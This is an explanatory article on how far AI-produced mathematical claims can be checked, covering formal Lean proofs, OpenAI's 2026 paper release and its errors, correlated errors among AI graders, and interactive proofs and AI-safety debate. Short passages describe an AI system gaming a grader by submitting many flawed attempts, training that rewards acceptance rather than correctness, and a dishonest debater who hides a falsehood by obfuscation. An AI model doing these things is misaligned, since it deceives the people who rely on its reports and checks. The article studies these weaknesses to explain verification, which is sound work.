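Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If theirs were the only reports, readers would have to trust that the agent had run the commands and reported the results accurately. But Sutherland published the exported file, the logs and the commands, and other people have repeated the checks. Someone who trusts none of them can download the file and run con-leche, which needs about 50 GB of memory.

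### A long certificate that is quick to check

The table compares this proof with the other kinds of evidence discussed so far. The trusted base in each row also includes the checking program, the compiler and the hardware.

| Evidence | Length | Checking effort | Trusted base | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7 for the prime 31,489 | one digit | 18 multiplications | Proth's theorem | why this number is prime when others of the same form are not |
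| Residue for F_24 | about 5 million digits | 16,777,215 squarings, or about 70 days on one core | Pépin's theorem | the factors, and whether the residue is right until someone repeats the test |
| Proof of exponentiation for a composite number of about 9 million digits | 102 MB | 10,046 multiplications | the soundness proof of the protocol, and challenges that the prover cannot predict | the factors |
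| Formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 61.6 GB | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | the definitions in the statement, the comparison of statements and Lean's logic | an argument that a person can follow |

The formal proof is by far the longest of these certificates, but checking it takes much less time than checking the residue for F_24. In total across all threads, con-leche needed about three and a half hours and nanoda about 37 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to repeat the test of F_24 on one core. By coincidence, the code has about as many lines as the test has squarings, but the squarings are much larger calculations and have to be done one after another.

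The length of the formal proof is also a poor guide to how long a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to be. Volunteers who removed everything that the final theorems did not use shortened the code by only about 8%, and the shortened version did not compile. Sernau's rewrite then shortened the code by more than 99% within five days of the release. An ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in one to two hours. Jay estimates that it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but this estimate relies on the ratio of pages to lines in the document that Alpöge had joked about.

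A formal proof can be short but slow to check. Once Pépin's theorem is in the library, a formal proof that F_24 is composite could in principle take only a few lines, but to check them the kernel would have to start with 3 and square repeatedly, 16,777,215 times. A proof of exponentiation could avoid most of this work, but it would leave a tiny probability of error, which a formal proof of the claim does not allow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is quick to check because it consists of more than a million separate pieces, and few of them require a long calculation.

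## Why do many mathematical claims by AI have no short certificate?

Every composite number, even F_24, has a factor that a checker could confirm with one division, and Pratt's theorem guarantees that every prime has a short certificate too. No such guarantee covers mathematical truths in general.

### Limits on the length of proofs

The difficulty already appears in simple logic. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its variables, such as "p or not p". Trying all 2^n combinations of values proves a tautology with n variables, but no computer could finish this for n = 100. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether some other kind of proof is always short. They allowed any proof system that can prove every tautology and nothing else, as long as its proofs can be checked in polynomial time. They showed that some such system has a proof of polynomial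 length for every tautology if and only if NP = coNP.

The question "Is this formula a tautology?" belongs to coNP because every "no" has a short certificate, namely values that make the formula false. Every other coNP question can be translated into this one. If every tautology had a short proof, every "yes" to a coNP question would therefore have a short certificate, and NP and coNP would be the same class.

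Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ. In that case, every proof system has tautologies whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. No single formula is hard for every system, since a system can adopt that formula as an axiom. For example, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a basic system behind many automatic solvers, needs exponentially long proofs that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Cook had already found short proofs of this fact in an extended version of resolution.

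Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if every NP question had a fast algorithm, the algorithm could answer "no" as quickly as "yes", and NP and coNP would be equal. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he doesn't expect such a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines.

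No computable function, however fast it grows, can limit the length of proofs for mathematics as a whole. Suppose that f were such a function for a consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, so that every provable statement with n symbols had a proof with at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can do this.

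In the same year, Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. For example, let G be the sentence "G has no proof in system S with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If S is consistent, G is true, because a shorter proof would let S prove both G and its negation. S can also prove G by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of G, but that proof itself has at least 10^100 symbols. Adding the axiom that S is consistent allows a proof of G in a few pages.

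Logicians construct sentences like G to be hard, so ordinary theorems may not be as hard. The theorems that AI systems have proved are also a biased sample, but toward short proofs, since each has at least one proof short enough to find.

### A finite claim with a 200-terabyte certificate

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

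A list of 7,824 colours certifies the first half of this result. It takes up less than a kilobyte, and a checker only has to go through the triples. The second half is that none of the 2^7825 colourings works. The team divided the problem into about a million cases and solved them in two days on 800 processor cores. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes. They published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, but rebuilding and checking the full proof from it takes about 30,000 hours of processor time.

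The claim is finite, so some certificate had to exist, even if it was only a list of all the colourings with a single-coloured triple marked in each. Nobody has shown that a proof must be anywhere near 200 terabytes long, and a new idea could shorten it to a few pages.

Better general algorithms are unlikely to help much. The colouring question is a case of 3-SAT, the problem of choosing truth values that meet a list of conditions on up to three variables each. The exponential time hypothesis was that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as about 2^(n · log log n/√log n), leaving out a constant in the exponent. When no choice of values works, a record of the algorithm's run proves it, so these proofs never need to grow as fast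 as 2^(cn). But the fraction log log n/√log n shrinks very slowly as n grows. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat CDCL, one of the two solving methods that Heule's team combined.

### What comes with an AI system's answer

How much work a claim leaves for the checker depends largely on what the AI system supplies with it.

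| What the system supplies | What the checker does | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit object, such as a factor or a colouring | Tests whether the object has the required property | The testing program |
| A formal proof | Runs a kernel and reads the formal statement | The kernel and the definitions in the statement |
| A computation, such as the residue of a primality test | Repeats it, or checks a proof that it ran correctly | The program, the hardware and the theorem that connects the result with the claim |
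| A proof in ordinary language | Reads every step | The reader's judgement and every result that the proof cites |
| A bare numerical answer | Compares it with a known answer, or solves the problem again | The source of the known answer or, failing that, the system itself |
| A conjecture | Tries cases and looks for a counterexample | That the untested cases resemble the tested ones |

An explicit object can still be hard to check. Suppose we want to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that this takes at least five colours, using a graph with 1,581 points. Anyone can inspect the graph, but checking the proof also takes a computation to show that four colours are not enough for it.

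OpenAI's model has since proved that at least six colours are necessary. The proof shows that any five-colouring of the plane would yield one of a more regular kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. It has been formalised in Lean. Gasarch (2026) had assumed in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that the model found a larger graph by a clever search. The result does imply, by an older theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős, that some finite graph with all its lines of length 1 needs six colours, but the argument doesn't produce one. Similarly, mathematicians know that F_24 has a factor but haven't found one.

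Proofs in ordinary language take the most human effort to check. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Reading one paper may not be enough to check a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a 62-page proof by OpenAI's model that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on results in two other new papers by the same model, so a reader who confirms all 62 pages has learned only that the theorem follows from those results.

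When an AI gives only a number as its answer, a checker has even less to work with, unless someone already knows the correct answer. For a conjecture, a checker has only the cases that someone has tried. Fermat's conjecture that every F_n is prime holds for n = 0 to 4 but fails at n = 5.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

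Published figures for how many of the results have formal proofs seem to disagree, because they count different things:

- On 12 November Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code.
- He also counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252.
- On 10 October Leech and colleagues counted problems. They found a complete Lean proof for 42% of the 372, or about 156.

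There are almost twice as many papers as problems, so counts by paper and by problem cannot match. Some papers may share a formal theorem, which could explain why 325 papers correspond to only 290 theorems. If each of the 252 theorems belongs to a different paper, about a third of the papers have code that at least states the main result.

Buzzard's example of a mismatch is a paper that proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The accompanying code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered the whole theorem, and Buzzard suspects the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements in the paper with those in the code, or compiled the code, though Buzzard knew of no reason to expect failures.

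Errors soon turned up in the papers without Lean code. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. A kernel would have rejected that step. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Seventeen known errors among 722 papers is a rate of about 2%, which is a minimum because mathematicians had had only four days to read them. OpenAI itself warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

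These counts are already out of date, because OpenAI keeps adding papers and formal proofs. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is number 378 in the collection, which began with 372 problems. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, links to a paper that OpenAI added on 23 November. The paper proves that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and Anthropic had released its own proof earlier that day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the study of them.

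### Certificates that are only missing

If a paper without Lean code contains a correct proof, a formal proof also exists, because someone could in principle expand each step until a program can check it. That formal proof would serve as the certificate, but nobody has produced it yet. The theorems in the three withdrawn papers may still be true, but the written arguments give no reason to think that formal proofs of them exist. A bare numerical answer or a conjecture may have no short certificate at all.

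Automatic formalization, in which an AI system writes the formal proof, is quickly supplying the missing certificates. In 2022 Fortnow's distant "dream task" for an AI system was to take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proof. Less than five years later, AI systems do this and also find their own proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, lists a project by Josef Urban that produced 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. Urban put the cost at about $100 in subscription fees.

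Formalization has also become a routine last step for new results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model solved ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of computing in total. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model turned each one into a Lean proof. (The $2,000 covers finding the solutions, not formalizing them.)

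Larger proofs take more computing, and their code may have little further use. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, note that Claude took 11 days to write the code for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They expect that code to have little lasting value because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. A team was already formalizing a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written version. The team tried to clean up the company's code, but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with AI help. Avigad and colleagues fear that a rushed effort could produce libraries that cost millions of dollars and that nobody uses.

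Their objection is weaker for a new theorem, where the main question is whether it is true. They accept this for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible", but the Lean proof leaves them little doubt that the result is correct.

However, the Lean proof does not make the written proof correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they use different arguments. At one point, the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They say the Lean code cannot show that the written proof is correct, but they don't say the written proof is wrong.

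A small experiment of theirs shows how an error can disappear when a proof is translated into Lean. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors and returned a correct proof. This gave the theorem a certificate without fixing the error in the written proof.

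Formal theorems can also be weaker than the papers they accompany. The Lean proof against the exponential time hypothesis gives a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but the refutation still holds. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes another paper from OpenAI's collection that requires a two-dimensional object, but the formal version omits this requirement.

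Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI models can find such discrepancies. They collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and judged that 110 did not match the mathematics they were supposed to express. The team looked for likely mistakes in the projects' revision histories, so this is not a typical error rate. The best model judged 82.7% of the statements correctly, while calling every statement a mismatch would have scored 56%. People therefore still have to read the statements. Even for the reference judgements, which came partly from an AI model, a person reviewed the cases in which the model was unsure.

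### Measuring AI with problems nobody has solved

Most mathematics tests for AI systems use problems with known answers, which can leak into training data. A test can use unsolved problems instead if a program can check the answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from the research organisation Epoch AI, pairs unsolved problems with such programs. "Find a factor of F_24" would suit this format well, but "Are infinitely many Fermat numbers composite?" would not, because no single object settles it.

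A test that requires a formal proof can cover more kinds of claim. Formal Conjectures, a collection started by Google DeepMind, states open conjectures in Lean, so a kernel can check any proposed proof. The format still works best for topics whose definitions are already in Lean's library. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of extra code, and a mistake in those lines could make the problem easier or even impossible.

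The benchmark lean-eval avoids this because its problems are meant to need at most about a page of new definitions. According to Lean's description, the problems are "usually not open" and preferably have a published informal solution, though people sometimes group lean-eval with tests built on open problems. It tests whether a system can produce a formal proof, often of mathematics that someone has already worked out.

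OpenAI's release gives a rough idea of how much a test based on explicit objects would miss. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements without producing a single object to test. The test would also miss some counterexamples, because showing that an object has the required property can take a long proof.

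Failure on an open problem is hard to interpret, since the object sought may not exist or the conjecture may be false. If the test doesn't limit the number of attempts, a system could also submit a thousand wrong factors of F_24 before a right one, and the program would discard the wrong ones. The final score would then not measure how often the system is wrong when no program can check its answers.

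## Can repeated agreement or a good record replace a certificate?

When an AI system gives an answer without a certificate, people can ask it again, ask a different system, or look at how often the first system was right in the past. Repetition works in primality testing because a theorem about composite numbers ensures that an error is very unlikely after twenty random trials, but nobody has a comparable theorem about AI systems.

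### Why repetition works for primes

The Miller–Rabin test never rejects a prime, but a composite can pass it with some bases. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that every odd composite N passes with at most a quarter of the bases from 1 to N − 1. For example, 65 passes with only six of its 64 bases (1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64). If a checker picks k bases independently and at random, a composite passes every time with probability at most 4^−k. For k = 20, this is about one in a trillion.

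This bound depends on two conditions. The checker must draw the bases, because a prover who wanted to pass 65 off as prime could offer 8, 18, 47 and 57, and every calculation would be correct. The limit of a quarter must also hold for every odd composite. Fermat's simpler test has no such limit. If a Carmichael number has only large prime factors, it passes Fermat's test for nearly every base, and a thousand repetitions would almost certainly all give the wrong answer.

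Even with Miller–Rabin, 4^−k is easy to misread. It limits the probability that a composite passes, not the probability that a number which passed is composite. The latter also depends on how common primes are among the candidates. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, uses Bayes' rule to connect the two:

P(composite, given a pass) ≤ 4^−k × P(composite) / P(prime),

where the probabilities on the right are those before the test. About one in 115 odd numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so there are 114 composites for every prime. If each composite passed a quarter of the time, 28 or 29 composites would survive one round for every prime. After 20 rounds, there would be about one composite for every ten billion primes.

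Among odd numbers the size of F_33, only about one in three billion is prime. After the same 20 rounds, there could be one composite for every 370 primes. Sixteen more rounds bring the figure back below one in a trillion. (These are worst cases, because most composites have far fewer misleading bases.)

### Asking the same system again

No theorem limits how often a language model is wrong about a given claim. Asking it twice is therefore not equivalent to running a primality test with two random bases, even though the model usually chooses its words with some randomness.

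Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time on average. If it has a 10% chance of error on every claim, three independent runs will all be wrong on only about one claim in a thousand. If it is instead always wrong on a tenth of the claims and always right on the rest, every run will be wrong on that same tenth, no matter how many runs there are. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In the second case, the claims the system always gets wrong are like Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass Fermat's test for every base coprime to them.

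*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected by asking models each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of the GPQA results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

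Part of the consistency came from the options' positions in the list, which have nothing to do with whether the options are true. More consistent answers were more often right in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, but the relationship was weak. The 48% is out of date because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models get more of these questions right, but a newer model can still be consistently wrong on the questions it misses.

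### Asking a different system

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false proofs. Out of 1,000 false proofs, the first model accepts 100. If the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's, it accepts ten of those 100, and the pair misses 1% of the false proofs. If it accepts 60 of those 100, the pair misses 6%, even though each model still accepts only 10% on its own.

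Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the graders' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of joint misses is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two graders each err 10% of the time, the probability that both err is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A joint error rate of 6% therefore means a correlation of about 0.56. At a correlation of 1, the graders always err together, so the second catches none of the first's errors.

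Measured correlations between different models' errors are well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They compared the families using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to classify a claim as true or false. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only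 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual error rates mattered more than the choice of family.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine such votes are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. These are judgements about everyday language, on which people also disagree,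 so the figures may not apply to mathematics.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%, because pairwise correlations don't capture how often a large group fails together. The exact figure is uncertain, since 17 is a small number and the program that graded the answers can misread them. The models also need not have given the same wrong answer, and disagreement would at least give a warning.

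Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to prove, without knowing the right answer, that two models share an error. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted a falsehood. This proves that there is an error without showing which claim is false, much as a failed primality test proves that a number is composite without finding a factor. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

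### How well AI graders find flawed proofs

A grader has more evidence when it can read a written proof than when it sees only the final answer. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct reference solution for each. Human experts had given 659 of the proofs a failing grade.

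All three models passed 45 of those 659. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect about three, given their separate error rates. The strictest model passed 63, so adding the other two caught only 18 more. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 out of 7, so they could easily pass a mostly correct proof with a gap. That may explain the 32 of the 45 cases where the human grade was 4 or 5, but the remaining 13 are still well above the expected three.

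About 7% of the flawed proofs passed all three models, yet one in seven of the proofs that passed all three was flawed. By Bayes' rule, the second share is higher because flawed proofs outnumbered sound ones by almost two to one. Among attempts at famous open problems, flawed proofs would outnumber sound ones by far more.

Grading is harder without a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had 14 models grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded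 0.53 without them. With the reference material, taking the most common of 16 grades improved on a single grade by only about 5%.

Graders differ widely in how often they accept faulty proofs, and some reject correct ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 accepted none of 53 faulty proofs, while Deepseek-Reasoner accepted 28. Deepseek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs.

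The evidence for strong models is more encouraging. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs accept it. One of the benchmark's creators checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, ten random ones would still all be correct about 6% of the time.

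These results don't rule out very good AI graders. But even if a grader accepts no false proofs in a test, no theorem guarantees that it will reject the next false proof, which may contain a kind of error that the test didn't include.

### What a track record is worth

A record of past successes is evidence, and for someone outside a field it may be the only evidence available. But it is an average over past problems. A system that was right on 95% of its earlier claims could have been right on 99% of the nine-tenths that were routine and only 59% of the tenth that were hard. For a new hard claim, the relevant figure is 59%.

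A grader's good record on one collection of proofs may not carry over to another. When Grayzel tried the same three models on a second collection of olympiad-style proofs, their ranking reversed, so anyone who had picked the best grader from the first collection would have had the worst one for the second.

AI systems still have short records in research mathematics. The First Proof project tests them on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, and its first formal benchmark had ten problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that expert referees accepted its system's proofs for six of the nine problems in its analysis, with at most minor revisions. They rejected two, and technical faults prevented a submission for the ninth. Six successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 93%.

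Adding more results is hard because the project's third batch, in October 2026, used different problems and a different scoring system. *From Solvers to Research* therefore warns against combining the two batches into one success rate. The AI system has also usually changed by the time a long record exists.

A record also depends on who checked the earlier claims. Errors that nobody has found count as successes, so the true error rate in OpenAI's October release may be higher than the known one. If the checker was an AI grader, the record measures how often that grader accepted the system's claims.

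A grader's errors matter most when the system can try repeatedly. Suppose a grader accepts just 5% of flawed proofs, and a system that cannot solve a problem writes 20 different flawed attempts. If the grader's verdicts are independent, it accepts at least one attempt with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the accepted attempt knows that it passed a strict grader, but not how many attempts were made. Training that rewards acceptance has a similar effect on a larger scale, because the system's record improves even if its proofs do not.

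### Fallis and Easwaran on probabilistic proof

Philosophers argued about whether high probability can replace proof long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1997 Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs, meaning no good reason connected with knowing what is true. His main example was a DNA computation in which strands in a test tube join up to represent routes through a network. If no strand represents a route that visits every point exactly once, there is almost certainly no such route. He later made the same argument about the Miller–Rabin test.

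Fallis compared these methods with proofs that mathematicians do accept. If the standard is certainty, testing a few more random bases can make an error less likely than a mistake in a very long proof. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills about 10,000 pages, and no single person has followed all of it. The standard can't be that every step is present either, because published proofs often leave steps to the reader. In *Probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list, Fallis explained that the case for accepting a probabilistic method must show both that it gives great certainty and that ordinary proofs have no other epistemic benefit that it lacks. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that they have none, and that results confirmed by such methods belonged in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

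Easwaran accepts Fallis's comparisons for the sake of argument but proposes a benefit of proofs that Fallis had missed. A proof is **transferable** if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. A list of bases that N has passed is not transferable, because the reader must trust that the author chose them at random. For example, 65 is composite but passes with the bases 8, 18, 47 and 57, so a list of only those bases would be misleading. Taking the bases from a fixed source, such as the digits of π, doesn't fully solve the problem, because an author who is free to choose N could search for a composite that passes with those bases.

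Pépin's test does better by this standard. The base is always 3, so a reader who repeats the squarings follows exactly the same steps as the author. Easwaran considers computer proofs a borderline case, because the reader still relies on a machine but can inspect any part of the calculation.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that Easwaran's definition of transferability is unsuitable and that randomised arguments are transferable under any suitable one. Easwaran grants that readers can repeat a random test with bases of their own, much as scientists repeat an experiment. He leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on transferability or accept this kind of repetition instead.

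Neither view gives good grounds for accepting an AI system's unsupported answer. Fallis's argument concerns methods whose chance of error people can calculate. By contrast, Easwaran points out that nobody can say how likely the lack of a known counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, would be if the conjecture were false. Nor can anyone say how likely an AI system would be to answer "yes" if a claim were false. If someone showed that this chance was below some small limit for every claim, Fallis's argument would favour accepting the answer.

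Even if an AI system has a good record, Easwaran's standard would exclude its unproved answer, because the reader would be relying on testimony. Asking the system again would not help the way new bases help with Miller–Rabin, since the reader would still have only the system's word. But Easwaran also notes that mathematicians rely on testimony and informal evidence all the time, as when they use results from outside their specialty or decide which conjectures to work on. A good record can likewise be a sound reason to spend a week looking for a proof of the system's claim.

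## Can debate or interactive proof supply the missing check?

A checker can ask an AI system follow-up questions that a prover can answer reliably only if the original claim is true, rather than repeating the original question.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Suppose a prover claims that 2 is not a square modulo 57, and the checker cannot factor 57. (The Jacobi symbol doesn't help, because (2/57) = 1.) The checker picks a random number r that shares no factor with 57, secretly tosses a coin, and sends either r² or 2r² modulo 57. For r = 5, these are 25 and 50. A prover who knows that 57 = 3 × 19 can tell which one the checker sent, because only r² is a square. If 2 were a square, 2r² would be a random square too, and the prover could only guess. The probability of guessing correctly in all twenty of twenty rounds would be about one in a million.

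This exchange is an **interactive proof**, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The checker works in polynomial time and uses random numbers. Soundness must hold against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power. A transcript of the exchange is not a certificate, though, because the two parties could have agreed on the random numbers beforehand. Zero-knowledge proofs are also interactive proofs. Aaronson describes how someone who has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could use one to make experts statistically certain of that fact, while revealing nothing about the proof except an upper bound on its length.

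Adi Shamir's theorem, published in 1992, states that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has an interactive proof. **PSPACE** is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so every tautology has an interactive proof, even if some have no short proof of the ordinary kind.

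A tiny formula shows the method. "Not x, or y" is false only when x = 1 and y = 0. The product x(1 − y) is 1 in that case and 0 in the other three, so the formula is a tautology only if the four products add up to 0. They actually add up to 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 0:

1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support the false total, the prover has to send something else, such as the constant 0.
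2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5, and works out the sum over y. The result is 5, while the prover's polynomial gives 0, so the checker rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so if the checker chooses at random among a billion values, the prover's false line matches the true one there with a probability of at most one in a billion. With more variables, the prover and checker remove one variable per round, and at the end the checker evaluates the formula's polynomial at a single point.

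The checker's work stays small, but an honest prover may have to add up 2^100 products for a formula with 100 variables. IP = PSPACE allows the prover unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. A system might therefore correctly determine that a claim is true and still be unable to answer the checker's questions. This makes the method incomplete in practice, but it is still sound.

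For many ordinary computations, an honest prover needs only polynomial time. Proofs of exponentiation, which are already in use, are one example. Protocols going back to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali let someone who has a long formal proof convince a checker with very little communication. These protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and they require the formal proof to exist already.

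### Two debaters and a judge

Shamir's method needs the formula itself, because the checker has to evaluate its polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. A mathematician's verdict on a step in a written proof has no such polynomial. Complexity theorists model this kind of judgement as an **oracle**, a black box that answers each question in one step. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. If a result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the checker would have to confirm each one.

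A second prover gets around this obstacle. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed **debate**, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, who acts as the checker. One debater gives an argument and the other attacks a step in it. The first debater then breaks that step into smaller ones, and the two repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. If a long written proof contained one wrong sign, a good critic could lead the judge to it.

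Irving and his co-authors proved in 2018 that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, and the result still holds when the computation consults an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can check a computation built from s logic gates by reading log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This figure doesn't count the debaters' work, and the 2018 theorem again assumes that they have unlimited computing power. According to Chen and colleagues, debate also requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth.

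### The debate about RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has made the two primes public. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano imagined a debate about whether this number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number is composite. To show that the test is reliable, this debater argues that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies with two claims:

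- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but cannot tell which. A debater who could reliably identify a false claim could keep halving the range until they had factored RSA-2048.

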